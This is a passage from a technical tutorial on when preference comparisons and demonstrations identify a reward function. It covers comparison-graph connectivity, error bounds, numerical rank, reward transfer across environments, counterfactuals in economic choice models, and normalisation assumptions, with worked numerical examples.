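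| Design | Pairs compared | Answers per pair | Algebraic connectivity | Largest standard error of a difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 9 | 100 | 9.8 | 0.60 |
| Star (one item compared with all others) | 9 | 100 | 100 | 0.28 |
| All pairs | 45 | 20 | 200 | 0.20 |

All three designs have rank 9, but they differ greatly in algebraic connectivity, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph Laplacian. It is zero for a disconnected graph and small for a graph with a bottleneck. If A has one row per answer, the Laplacian is AᵀA, so the algebraic connectivity is the square of A's second-smallest singular value. The smallest singular value is zero and corresponds to the constant vector.

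The ninefold advantage depends on the probabilities being near one half. If the ten rewards are evenly spaced one unit apart and the chain runs in order, the standard error of the estimated difference between its ends is 0.68, against 0.66 when all pairs are compared. Most of the extra pairs are so uneven that their answers carry little information.

### Guarantees for any comparison graph

Two papers from October 2026 prove bounds for the usual estimate, which is the set of rewards that makes the observed answers most probable. The bounds don't require the comparisons to form a regular or random pattern. In both papers, the wires' conductances are the numbers of answers.

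Han and colleagues bound the error in every difference at once. With probability at least 1 − 1/n², the error for each pair among n items is at most a constant times

√(R log n) + (log n)²/λ,

where R is the effective resistance between the two items and λ is the algebraic connectivity. They assume that the range of the rewards stays bounded as n grows and that λ grows faster than (log n)². If the first term is sufficiently dominant for a given pair, the error in that pair's difference is also approximately normal, with the variance that the electrical calculation gives.

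Some reward differences are harder to estimate than others. For example, a dataset might contain two groups of three items, with 100 answers for each pair within a group but only 5 for the one pair that connects the groups. If all choice probabilities are near one half, the estimated reward differences have a standard error of 0.16 within a group and about 0.9 between groups.

In *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs*, Yang and Ma (2026) show that if the rewards have mean zero, then with high probability the error in every item's reward is at most a constant times κ(log n)^(3/2)/√λ. κ is the exponential of the gap between the highest and lowest reward, and the connectivity λ must be at least a constant times κ² log n. This requirement is weaker than Han and colleagues' when the range of rewards is bounded, but it becomes severe when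 the range is wide. A gap of 4.6 makes κ about 100, which requires 10,000 times the connectivity needed when all rewards are equal.

The proof uses the set of items whose errors exceed the median error by more than a threshold. Each increase of the threshold by a fixed step, proportional to κ√(log n/λ), removes at least three quarters of the remaining items. No items remain after a number of steps proportional to log n, which limits the largest error.

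Adding comparisons can't reduce λ, so it never weakens this guarantee. Several earlier bounds grew with the ratio of the highest to the lowest probability of sampling a pair, so extra comparisons of popular items could loosen those bounds. Yang and Ma's bound holds even if an adversary sees the first answers before choosing which pairs to add.

Both theorems can require more answers than a design needs. In a chain of n items with m answers per link, λ is about π²m/n², so both theorems require m to grow faster than n². But for near-even comparisons, the variance of the estimated difference between the two end items is only about 4n/m, so m only needs to grow somewhat faster than n.

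### Choosing a minimal set of questions

Drago and colleagues want to learn the rewards of all SA state–action pairs at each step using a minimal set of questions. They define the index of a set as the smallest value of p(1 − p) among its questions, which is at most 1/4. For a chain of questions with index V, they prove that a number of answers of order

S⁴A⁴H log(1/δ)/(ε²V²)

is enough to bring the error below ε with probability 1 − δ, up to logarithmic factors and assuming the largest reward is not too big. The best chain therefore sorts the state–action pairs by reward and compares each with its neighbour, which makes the most uneven question as even as possible.

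Part of the S⁴A⁴ comes from poor conditioning. With one reward fixed, the smallest singular value of a chain's matrix is about π/(2SA), or 0.039 for 40 items, so errors in the log odds can grow up to 26-fold. (The paper gives π/(2SA) as a lower bound. The exact value, 2 sin(π/(4SA + 2)), is slightly smaller, but this changes only the constants.)

The bound overstates how many answers uneven questions need because it uses an inequality that doesn't account for how little p̂ varies when p is near 0 or 1. This is why V appears squared. According to the bound, a question with p = 0.99 needs about 640 times as many answers as one with p = 0.5, whereas the standard error formula gives a factor of 25.

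Since the order of the rewards is unknown at first, the paper's search algorithm, λ-SQE, starts with every pair at a step and works by elimination:

1. It asks each remaining question once and updates upper and lower confidence bounds on that question's p(1 − p).
2. Using the lower bounds, it finds the tree of questions with the highest index among those that connect all the items.
3. For each question outside this tree, it finds the best tree that includes the question, using the upper bounds. If even this tree has a lower index than the first one, it drops the question.
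4. It stops when only one tree remains, or when the best index under the upper bounds is at most 1 + λ times the best under the lower bounds. Here λ is a tolerance that the user sets.

A second algorithm then puts further answers into the chosen tree and calculates the rewards from it alone.

In simulations with three states, three actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the search took about 4,300 rounds with a tolerance of 0.1 and about 340 with a tolerance of 1. The average index at each step was between 0.242 and 0.247 with the smaller tolerance and between 0.239 and 0.244 with the larger one, so the longer search barely raised the index. With rewards up to 5, the search took about 191,000 and 4,600 rounds, and the two tolerances again gave almost the same index.

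These simulations also show that using a minimal set of comparisons makes the estimates less precise. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the probability of preferring one state–action pair to another is always between 27% and 73%. For nine items with near-even comparisons, the variance of the estimated reward difference between the ends of a chain is eight times as large as when the same number of answers is spread over all pairs. The search collects answers about all the pairs, but the final estimate leaves out those outside the tree. They could be included without collecting any more.

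Drago and colleagues conclude that a learner should compare options that are as similar as possible, and they suggest that this may be a drawback of the Bradley–Terry model. Comparing similar options does help to measure the difference between two given items, but smaller gaps are not always better. Suppose two items differ by 4.6 and 100 answers are available. Comparing them directly gives a standard error of 1.0. Comparing each with an item halfway between them, using 50 answers per comparison, reduces it to 0.69. Using three evenly spaced intermediate items raises it again to 0.94, because the errors of four comparisons add up.

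The same trade-off applies to rewards built from features. To measure how much judges value length, a designer can choose how much two responses differ in length. If the lengths are almost identical, judges split close to 50–50 however much they value length. The estimate is most accurate when the difference in reward is about 2.4, so that the response with the higher reward wins 92% of the time.

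### Error in the data's own covariance

For a reward built from features with weights θ, let xᵢ be the difference in features between the two options in comparison i. The data covariance is

Σ = (x₁x₁ᵀ + … + xₙxₙᵀ)/n.

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) measure the error e = θ̂ − θ by ‖e‖_Σ = √(eᵀΣe), the root mean square error in the predicted log odds over the pairs in the dataset. They prove that if the d features and their weights are bounded, this error is at most of order √((d + log(1/δ))/n) with probability 1 − δ. A small regularisation term keeps the result valid when Σ has no inverse.

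The guarantee only loosely bounds the error in directions that the data rarely cover. Suppose that the responses differ by one unit of length in 99% of comparisons and by one unit of accuracy in the other 1%. If the estimated weight on length is exactly right and the weight on accuracy is wrong by 2, the covariance-weighted error is √(0.01 × 2²) = 0.2.

Ge and colleagues note that the weighted error limits the ordinary error only if the smallest eigenvalue of Σ is bounded away from zero. The ordinary error is at most the weighted error divided by the square root of that eigenvalue. In the example the square root is 0.1, so a weighted error of 0.2 allows an ordinary error of up to 2. As the options in every comparison become more alike, Σ tends to zero and the bound becomes useless.

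Zhu and colleagues show that this can lead to a poor decision. They construct a problem with four actions in which the action with the highest estimated reward falls short of the best one by at least 0.1 on average, for any number of comparisons above one. In their simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, the weighted error shrank as expected, but the choice of action stayed poor. A pessimistic learner, which picks the action with the highest lower confidence bound, improved steadily because it avoids actions whose estimated rewards are high only because the data barely constrain them.

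Zhu and colleagues suggest that a learner who can ask more questions should ask for a comparison of the two options whose feature difference the existing data cover worst. For separate items, Σ is the graph Laplacian divided by n, so without regularisation these are the two items with the highest effective resistance between them. In the ten-item chain, they are the two ends, and another 100 answers comparing them would close the chain into a ring and reduce the largest standard error from 0.60 to 0.32.

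### Reporting a numerical rank

Standard software calculates a rank by counting singular values above a cut-off set for rounding error, often around 10⁻¹⁵ of the largest. That cut-off has nothing to do with the error in human answers. A numerical rank should count the directions that the data determine accurately enough for some stated purpose, which an analyst can do as follows:

1. Derive the directions that exact data would leave free, such as an additive constant or a potential, and report the exact rank.
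2. Choose units for the unknowns so that a change of 1 matters about equally in each. Measuring length in words or in pages changes the singular values.
3. Divide each equation by the standard error of its right-hand side. For comparisons, this means multiplying by √(m p(1 − p)), with p taken from the fitted model so that unanimous answers don't cause trouble. If the errors are independent, a direction with singular value σ then has a standard error of 1/σ.
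4. Decide on the largest acceptable standard error t, preferably before seeing the results, and count the singular values of at least 1/t. If the matrix itself contains estimates, count only those that also exceed a bound on the error in the weighted matrix, as in Rolland and colleagues' check.
5. Report this count together with t, the singular values on either side of the cut-off, and the directions that fall below it.

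For the ten items with 900 near-even answers and t = 0.25, the cut-off is 4. Comparing all pairs gives nine singular values of 7.1, so the numerical rank equals the exact rank of 9. Only two of the chain's nonzero singular values, 1.6 and 3.1, are below the cut-off, so its numerical rank is 7. The two poorly determined directions are a gradual rise in reward from one end of the chain to the other, and a difference in reward between the middle of the chain and both ends.

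## Questions the data can answer without fixing the reward

We can still answer some questions about a reward function well even when the data determine it poorly or not at all. In the chain of ten items, the estimated difference between the two ends has a standard error of 0.60, but the standard error for two neighbours is only 0.20.

### Combinations of observed rows

The answer to many questions about a reward function is a weighted sum q · r of the unknown rewards, such as the difference in reward between two responses or the expected return of a policy. Exact data Ar = y determine this sum if and only if q is a linear combination of the rows of A.

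*Proof.* Suppose q = c₁a₁ + … + cₙaₙ, where a₁, …, aₙ are the rows. Then every reward function that fits the data gives the answer c₁y₁ + … + cₙyₙ. Now suppose q is not a combination of the rows. The vectors orthogonal to the whole null space are exactly the combinations of the rows, so some v in the null space has q · v ≠ 0. Adding tv to the rewards leaves every equation satisfied and changes the answer by t(q · v), which can be any number. ∎

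The data therefore either determine the answer exactly or, without further limits on the rewards, exclude no answer. They determine it if appending q to the matrix as an extra row leaves the rank unchanged.

Suppose the reward of a response is a weighted sum of its helpfulness, accuracy and length. Judges have compared two kinds of pairs. In the first kind, the responses differ by one unit of helpfulness, which gives the row (1, 0, 0) and log odds of 1.0. In the second, one response is both more accurate and longer by one unit, which gives the row (0, 1, 1) and log odds of 0.6. Three of the weightings that fit are:

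| Helpfulness | Accuracy | Length | Answer to (1, 2, 2) | Answer to (0, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 2.2 | 0.9 |

The question (1, 2, 2) is about a response that is one unit more helpful, two units more accurate and two units longer than another. This vector is the first row plus twice the second, so the answer is 1.0 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.2, and judges should prefer that response 90% of the time. The answer to (0, 1, 0) is the weight on accuracy alone. It changes along the unresolved direction (0, 1, −1), so the data do not determine it.

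With noisy data, the errors combine with the same weights as the rows. If the errors in the two log odds are independent and each has a standard error of 0.1, the answer of 2.2 has a standard error of √(0.1² + 0.2²), or about 0.22.

The data can answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether one response is better than another, without determining the size of the difference. For example, if we know that the weight on accuracy isn't negative, a response with one more unit of helpfulness and one more of accuracy is better by at least 1.0. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives the general criterion that the data identify any quantity that is the same for all rewards consistent with the observed choices.

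### Undetected changes and tolerable changes

Skalse and colleagues apply this criterion by checking whether every change to the reward function that would leave the data from a given source the same also makes no difference to the intended use. If so, the data are sufficient for that use.

Let f be the function that turns a reward function into the data it would produce, and g the function that turns it into the output somebody wants, such as an optimal policy. The requirement is that, for all R₁ and R₂,

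f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

If f and g are linear, with matrices A and B, this holds when the null space of A lies inside the null space of B, or equivalently, when every row of B is a linear combination of the rows of A. The test above is the case where B has one row. The framework is mostly a definition, and the paper's main contribution is working out the two sets for particular kinds of data and uses.

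For the use that matters most, finding an optimal policy, the set of tolerable changes is large. Skalse and colleagues prove that R₂ has the same optimal actions as R₁ exactly when some function Ψ of the state satisfies

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality for the actions that are optimal under R₁ and no others. Ψ is then the highest expected return under R₂. Potential shaping and positive rescaling meet this condition, but so does lowering the reward of a bad action by any amount. Exact returns, Bradley–Terry comparisons and demonstrations from optimal or soft-optimal agents are therefore all sufficient for finding an optimal policy in the environment that produced them. Noiseless comparisons are not always sufficient, because they can't show whether a gamble is worth taking.

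Other uses require less ambiguity about the reward. Skalse and Abate point out that understanding an agent's motives requires knowing its true aims, but imitating it doesn't.

Two sources of data that miss different information about the reward can also leave less ambiguity together than either does alone, as action values and exact returns do. Action values reveal each action's expected reward, but not how that reward depends on the state the action leads to. Exact returns show this dependence, but leave some potential shaping undetected.

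### The same reward in another environment

Rewards that produce the same behaviour in one environment can produce different behaviour in another, because potential shaping depends on the transition probabilities. In the earlier example, the agent tossed a coin between action a, which led to state 1, and action b, which led to state 2. Its behaviour fitted both a constant reward and one that made state 2 worth 2 more than state 1 but penalised b by 1.

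If the effects of the actions are swapped, so that a leads to state 2 and b to state 1, an agent with the constant reward still chooses each action half the time. With the other reward, a avoids the penalty of 1 and brings a discounted benefit of 0.5 × 2 = 1. The log odds of choosing a are 2, so the agent chooses it 88% of the time. Before the swap, b led to state 2, so the penalty on b cancelled the benefit of getting there.

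Skalse and colleagues prove a more pessimistic result for rewards that may depend on the next state. Suppose an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability, and the data determine only that its expected reward is 5. The rewards for reaching X and Y could be 5 and 5, 10 and 0, or −90 and 100. If the action always leads to X in a new environment, its expected reward there could be any number. According to the theorem, the same is true of every state-action pair whose transition probabilities differ even slightly between the two environments.

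This follows from the row test. The old and new expected rewards are weighted sums of the same rewards, with the old and new transition probabilities as coefficients. Both lists of probabilities add up to one, so if they differ, neither is a multiple of the other, and the old expected reward does not determine the new one. But a slight difference in probabilities has a large effect only if some rewards are very large. If all rewards lie between 0 and 10, moving 1% of the probability from one next state to another changes an action's expected reward by at most 0.1.

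### A test for a third environment

Rolland and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the reward depends only on the state and the action. They ask when demonstrations from two soft-optimal agents, each in its own environment, are enough to find the soft-optimal policy in a third environment.

Two agents fail to detect a change u to the reward if it counts as shaping in both of their environments, so that

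u(s, a) = w₁(s) − γ₁E₁[w₁(s′)] = w₂(s) − γ₂E₂[w₂(s′)]

for some functions w₁ and w₂. By the formula for a single agent, the change leaves the soft-optimal policy in the third environment as it was exactly when it counts as shaping there too:

u(s, a) = w₃(s) − γ₃E₃[w₃(s′)].

Let rank₁₂ be the rank of the matrix in the two-agent condition, and rank₁₂₃ the rank of the corresponding matrix for three agents. The changes that satisfy the first line form a space of dimension 2|S| − rank₁₂. Those that satisfy both lines form a space of dimension 3|S| − rank₁₂₃, since each change fixes w₁, w₂ and w₃ when the discount factors are below 1. The second space lies inside the first, so the two are equal exactly when their dimensions are equal, which gives

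rank₁₂₃ = rank₁₂ + |S|.

If this holds, every reward that fits the two agents leads to the right policy in the third environment; otherwise, at least one leads to a worse policy. An equivalent condition is that watching a third agent in the third environment would reveal nothing new about the reward. By contrast, in the two-state example, where only one agent was observed, watching another in the swapped environment would determine the reward up to a constant.

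The test needs only the transition probabilities and discount factors, so a researcher can run it before collecting any demonstrations. The derivation uses only the single-agent formula and equation counting. Sampling errors in estimated transition matrices can distort both ranks.

Rolland and colleagues also consider two agents that act in the same environment with different discount factors. The agents' demonstrations transfer to any third discount factor if the transition matrix of some action commutes with those of all the others, meaning that taking that action before or after any other gives the same distribution over states. Without this condition, transfer can fail. In the paper's example with three states and two actions, rank₁₂ is 4, so transfer requires rank₁₂₃ to be 7, but it is 8. The condition isn't necessary, though. It does not hold exactly in the windy grid, because moves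 at the edge have no effect, yet two agents were enough to predict the behaviour of a third with another discount factor.

The main experiment used the same grid, where the reward cannot be identified from any number of agents. Adding agents with different wind distributions stopped reducing the ambiguity after the fourth, and at that point the transfer test succeeded for new distributions. The researchers trained a policy on the recovered reward under a new wind distribution, and it matched the policy trained on the true reward, even though the two rewards differed by more than a constant.

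In the investment model, the productivity shocks in the third environment had a standard deviation of 0.6, 15 times the larger of the two observed values. The transfer test still succeeded, so none of the 248 free dimensions affected the firm's behaviour there.

Surprisingly, transfer works for such a different environment. This may be because most of the unresolved changes are functions that alternate rapidly between neighbouring levels of productivity. Their expected next values are close to zero under both observed sizes of shock, and larger shocks also average them out. If so, transfer to an environment with much smaller shocks would probably fail.

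A learner can also choose a single reward by convention before transferring it to a new environment. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) fixes the average reward in each state under a chosen policy, then solves the equations for the old and new environments jointly, which makes the result less sensitive to estimation errors from the old one. This does not remove the ambiguity, and if the rank test fails, a different convention can lead to a different policy.

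### Counterfactuals in economics

Economists often estimate the payoffs of people or firms to predict how they would respond to a new policy. Such a prediction, called a counterfactual, is identified if every payoff function that fits the data gives the same prediction. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for identification. The agents in these models have hidden random tastes, and they behave like soft-optimal agents when the taste shocks follow a Gumbel distribution.

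Several of the results follow from potential shaping. Suppose a government pays firms a known subsidy for certain actions. If two payoff functions differ by a shaping term, they still differ by that term after the subsidy is added to both, so they predict the same response. They also agree after all payoffs are multiplied by the same positive number, because a multiple of a shaping term is another shaping term. Removing an action also preserves the agreement, as long as the states and the effects of the other actions stay the same.

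The data usually do not determine how behaviour would respond if different payoffs changed by different percentages. Kalouptsidi and colleagues study changes that make the new payoffs a linear function of the old ones plus known amounts. They prove that only three kinds have identified effects on behaviour whatever the transition probabilities: adding amounts known in advance, multiplying every payoff by the same number, and adding the same amount to every payoff. For any other change, whether the effect is identified depends on the transition probabilities.

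If the transition probabilities themselves change, the condition is that for every action a and some reference action J, the matrix

(I − γTₐ)(I − γT_J)⁻¹

is the same before and after, where Tₐ is the transition matrix of action a. This is equivalent to the rank test of Rolland and colleagues for a single observed agent.

A simulated firm shows how much these conditions matter. In each period, the firm decides whether to be active in a market. It pays an entry cost, then a fixed cost in each further period it stays, and receives a scrap value when it leaves. Researchers rarely have data on all three, so they usually assume that the scrap value or the fixed cost is zero. The table shows the true payoffs and the estimates under each assumption, along with the probability that a firm outside the market enters when demand is low.

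| | True payoffs | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Fixed cost | 5.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Probability of entry at present | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| With an entry subsidy of 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| With the entry cost cut by 10% | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |

The three columns differ only by potential shaping. With a discount factor of 0.95, raising the scrap value by x and the entry cost by 0.95x while lowering the fixed cost by 0.05x leaves behaviour unchanged. The second column has x = −10 and the third has x = 110.

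The two policies are identical for the true firm, because 10% of 9 is 0.9. But 10% of 113.5 is a subsidy of 11.35, and 10% of a negative cost is a small tax, so one estimate greatly exaggerates the effect and the other has the wrong sign. Predictions about a change in the demand process agree in all three columns, because the free potential depends only on whether the firm was active in the previous period, and a change in demand does not alter how the firm's actions affect whether it was active.

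An estimated reward can predict the firm's behaviour correctly and still give the wrong figure for its gain. For a subsidy of a known amount, both predictions are correct, because shaping shifts the firm's value by the same amount before and after the subsidy, and the shift cancels. If all payoffs double, the shift doubles too and no longer cancels, so the predicted gain depends on the unknown potential even though the predicted behaviour doesn't.

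Kalouptsidi and colleagues also studied whether US landowners plant crops, using annual land-use data from several hundred counties. For one estimate, they assumed that leaving land out of crops had no costs or benefits apart from the observed returns. For the other, they used farmland resale prices as a measure of the value function, which removes the usual ambiguity because that ambiguity comes from not knowing the value function. Based on the price data, they rejected the assumption behind the first estimate.

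Both estimates gave the same long-run elasticity, 0.57, so a 10% rise in crop returns would expand cropland by roughly 5.7%. For a policy resembling a fertiliser tax, the first predicted a 32% increase in cropland and the second a 16% decrease. The tax was set at 10% of the benefit of leaving a field fallow for a year before replanting. According to the first estimate, planting after a fallow year cost far more than planting straight after crops, about $2,584 an acre against $722, so the supposed benefit was negative and the tax became a subsidy. With the price data, planting after a fallow year was slightly cheaper. (The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign, but the description and the results fit a tax defined in this way.)

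### Choosing for the worst remaining reward

When the data leave a question open, we can still ask how widely the possible answers vary. In *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues show that when the outcome of interest is a single number, its possible values form an interval whose endpoints we can compute.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use such ranges to make decisions. They object that the framework of Skalse and colleagues is hard to apply beyond simple cases, and that it classifies data as insufficient without measuring how much harm the ambiguity could do. In their approach, each possible choice x has a loss L(r, x) that depends on the true reward r. Because r is unknown, the learner picks the x that minimises

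max L(r, x),

where the maximum is over all reward functions that fit the feedback. The resulting minimum measures how uninformative the feedback is for the purpose at hand.

When the task is to estimate a single number whose possible values run from m to M, the midpoint, (M + m)/2, has the smallest worst-case error. An estimate x can be wrong by as much as the larger of M − x and x − m, and at the midpoint both equal (M − m)/2. In the example with three weights, the row test shows that the weight on accuracy has no limits, so the worst-case error is infinite. If the weights on accuracy and length must both be nonnegative, the weight on accuracy lies between 0 and 0.6, and the cautious estimate is 0.3, with an error of at most 0.3.

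The paper's algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how much better one policy is than another. It uses noiseless comparisons and demonstrations from agents that may fall short of the best return by a stated amount. Rewards must lie between 0 and 1, which keeps the range of possible differences finite. The algorithm finds the ends of this range, m and M, by solving two convex optimisation problems, and returns their midpoint.

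Lazzati and Metelli prove that an amount of data proportional to 1/ε² is enough to bring the error within ε of the smallest possible worst-case error. This guarantee requires that some reward function satisfy every constraint by a margin, so it doesn't cover demonstrators assumed to be exactly optimal, because that assumption leaves no margin. The amount of data needed also grows as the margin shrinks, which can happen when the feedback narrows down the reward closely.

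In a simulated example, a person called Alice values three items on a three-lane road: a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. One policy always steers right and the other always steers left. Under Alice's true values, the expected return of steering right is 0.39 higher. The learner received one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories. Differences in expected return from −0.62 to 1.02 were consistent with this feedback, so the algorithm returned the midpoint, 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82. Picking an arbitrary reward function that fit the feedback could have produced an error of up to 1.64. The algorithm's actual error was 0.19, but the range includes zero, so the feedback did not determine which policy Alice preferred.

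This worst-case rule ignores how plausible each remaining reward is. Suppose accuracy and length have nonnegative weights that add up to 0.6, and a designer must choose one of three improvements to a response: one more unit of accuracy, one more unit of length, or half a unit of each. The first two are each worth between 0 and 0.6, and the third is worth 0.3 whatever the weights. If the loss is how far a choice falls short of the best option, either of the first two can lose 0.6 but the compromise can lose at most 0.3, so the rule chooses the compromise. If experience suggests that users nearly always care about accuracy and not about length, the compromise loses about 0.3 nearly every time. Lazzati and Metelli accept this because they assume that the learner has no probabilities for the remaining rewards. A learner with a trustworthy prior could do better on average.

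The choice of loss also affects how cautious the rule is. Suppose an optional change to a response is worth between −0.1 and 0.9. A rule that maximises the worst possible reward rejects the change, because it might do harm. A rule that minimises the worst shortfall from the best option accepts it, because accepting can lose at most 0.1 and rejecting could lose 0.9. Lazzati and Metelli use the second kind of loss to choose policies.

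When the task is to output a whole reward function, the choice that minimizes the largest possible error may not fit the feedback. If the learner knows only that three weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, each weight could be anywhere between 0 and 1. To minimize the largest possible error in any weight, the learner must set all three to 0.5, but they then add up to 1.5 instead of 1.

Lazzati and Metelli recommend collecting more feedback when the worst-case loss is too high. For the choice among the three improvements, judges could compare two responses that differ only in accuracy. This would add the row (0, 1, 0), which would determine both unknown weights and therefore which improvement is best.

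## Assumptions that select one reward

An analyst who cannot collect more feedback, and does not want to plan for the worst reward that fits the data, can add a restriction that leaves only one reward function. Some restrictions only set a convention for writing down what the data already determine. They are easy to confuse with restrictions that settle something about the reward that the data leave open.

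### Conventions and assumptions

Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, gives a criterion for telling conventions from assumptions. Values of the unknowns that the model treats as equivalent form a group. A normalisation picks one member from each group, and it is harmless for any quantity that has the same value throughout each group. In the example of the three responses, rewards that differ by a constant form a group. Setting r(C) = 0 is therefore a convention for someone who wants to know which response is best, but an assumption for someone who sends a response only if its reward is above a threshold.

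Comparing rewards by percentage is a common mistake, because the percentage depends on where zero is set. Gao points out that warming from 1°C to 11°C is an increase of 1,000% in Celsius, 53% in Fahrenheit and 3.6% in Kelvin. Similarly, if A and B have rewards of 1.2 and 0.4, A's is 200% higher, but if they have rewards of 101.2 and 100.4, A's is only 0.8% higher, though the preference probabilities are the same.

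A harmless convention can also become an assumption when the analyst combines it with another convention. Requiring all rewards to be nonnegative doesn't restrict how the three responses compare as long as c is free, because a large enough c always satisfies the requirement. If the analyst also sets r(C) = 0, the requirement implies that no response is worse than C.

### Fixing the reward of one action

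For a soft-optimal agent, analysts often set the reward of some reference action J to zero in every state. The formula for a single agent then becomes

V(s) − γE[V(s′) | s, J] = −λ log π(J|s),

with one equation and one unknown for each state. Since γ is below 1, there is always exactly one solution, so this restriction makes the reward unique whatever the agent does. For the same reason, no demonstrations from that environment could ever contradict it.

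*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* covers a wider family of restrictions, which fix the average reward in each state under some reference policy. A policy that always takes J gives the restriction above, and a uniformly random policy makes the rewards in each state add to zero. An analyst can skip the normalisation and use λ log π(a|s) as the reward when comparing the expected returns of policies under the same transition probabilities and discount factor. If somebody has recorded actual rewards for the reference actions, the average is a measurement, and the restriction adds information.

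In the two-state example with the coin-tossing agent, setting the reward of a to zero in both states selects the explanation in which the agent is indifferent. If the other explanation is true, the analyst will wrongly predict that the agent will still toss a coin after the effects of the actions are swapped.

The selected reward can also be hard to interpret. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) models farmers who plant corn or soybeans, and sets the soybean payoff to zero. The recovered corn payoff is corn's true advantage over soybeans this year, adjusted for how this year's crop affects next year's soybean payoff. If soybeans earn 20 less after soybeans than after corn and the discount factor is 0.9, the recovered corn payoff will be 18 higher than corn's true advantage this year.

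When several firms compete, even the predicted response to a subsidy of known size can depend on the normalisation. According to *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), this is because the subsidy changes one firm's behaviour, and its rivals respond to that change much as they would to new transition probabilities.

### Restrictions that repeat the data

Adding as many independent restrictions as there are free dimensions does not guarantee a unique answer. In August 2026, Keränen's *A Note on the Identification Step* corrected a theorem that relied on such a count, from Martin Beraja's 2023 paper on predicting how an economy would respond to a new policy rule. In Beraja's main example, each equation of the model has twelve unknown coefficients. Matching the data imposes six linear conditions, and the theorem requires six more restrictions that are independent of one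 another.

There are twelve restrictions in total, but the rank is eleven because two of them are equivalent. One excludes last period's interest rate from the equation, and the other excludes the central bank's random policy shock. Both variables influence the economy only through the central bank's rule, so in any equation that agrees with the data, the coefficient on last period's rate is 0.6 times the coefficient on the shock, and if either is zero, both are. Keränen shows that the remaining freedom affects predictions. Under a new policy rule, output's immediate response to a demand shock is 3.51 in the true model, but 4.32 in another model that meets all the conditions.

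The correction replaces "independent" with a rank condition that also applies to rewards. Let the columns of N be a basis for the d − k unresolved directions, and write the added restrictions as Rr = c. If some reward satisfies both the data and the restrictions, it is unique if and only if RN has rank d − k.

*Proof.* Every reward that fits the data has the form r₀ + Nz for some vector z. The restrictions then become RNz = c − Rr₀, and if this has a solution, it has only one exactly when the columns of RN are independent. ∎

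The earlier example with six items in two groups shows how easily the count misleads. The comparisons have rank 4 and leave the constants c₁ and c₂ free. Suppose an analyst adds

r(C) = 0 and r(A) + r(B) + r(C) = 1.6.

These two restrictions are independent of each other, but they raise the rank only from 4 to 5, which is too low to determine six unknowns. The data already imply that r(A) + r(B) + r(C) = 3c₁ + 1.6, so both restrictions reduce to c₁ = 0, and the rows of RN are (1, 0) and (3, 0). Whether A is better than D remains open. If the analyst had set the sum to zero, the restrictions would have contradicted the data.

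Replacing the second restriction with r(F) = 0 brings the rank to 6 and makes the reward unique. It also makes C and F equally good, which puts D ahead of A by 0.8, although nobody compared items across the groups. The rank condition can't show whether an added restriction is true.

### Feature spaces

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, r = Φw, where each column of Φ lists one feature's value for every option. The feature space is the set of all rewards of this form. If two rewards in the feature space fit the data, their difference is in both the feature space and the null space of A. The data therefore determine the reward if and only if these two spaces share only the zero vector.

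With three options and exact comparisons, the null space is the line through (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), and two features span a plane through the origin. The comparisons determine both feature weights only if the line meets the plane at the origin alone. If the features are length, with values (1, 2, 3), and number of sources, with values (3, 2, 1), their sum is (4, 4, 4), so the line lies in the plane. Raising both weights by the same amount then raises every reward equally, and no comparison reveals the change. If the numbers of sources are instead (3, 1, 1), the only constant combination of the features is zero, so the comparisons determine both weights.

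A feature space always fails this test if it has more dimensions than there are independent constraints. If the two numbers are equal, the test can succeed, but the data cannot show whether the features are right. In the example, two weights can reproduce any two log odds, so the wrong features would still fit perfectly.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state a version for soft-optimal agents as

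rank [Φ, Ξ] = rank Φ + rank Ξ,

where the columns of Ξ span the potential-shaping changes. Anyone who knows the transition probabilities can check this before collecting demonstrations. With 18 states and 5 actions, shaping takes up 18 of the 90 dimensions, so at most 72 independent features can pass. The three features of the investment model fail if capital is continuous.

The matrix Ξ also includes a column for each safety cost that the agent must keep below a limit, because behavior constrained by a limit doesn't fully reveal the reward. In one example from the paper, an agent has two actions with rewards of 0 and 2 and would choose the better one 88% of the time, but a rule caps this at 75%. An observer who knows about the cap can conclude only that the rewards differ by at least 1.1, while one who doesn't would infer a difference of exactly 1.1.

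Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that predicting behaviour for all nearby transition probabilities and all safety limits requires knowing the reward up to a constant. Unrestricted demonstrations in one environment with more than one state never determine the reward that precisely.

### One nonzero reward among four

Some assumptions can achieve more than equation counting suggests. Suppose there are four unknown rewards and two exact scores:

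r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄ = 5
r₁ + 2r₂ + 3r₃ + 4r₄ = 15

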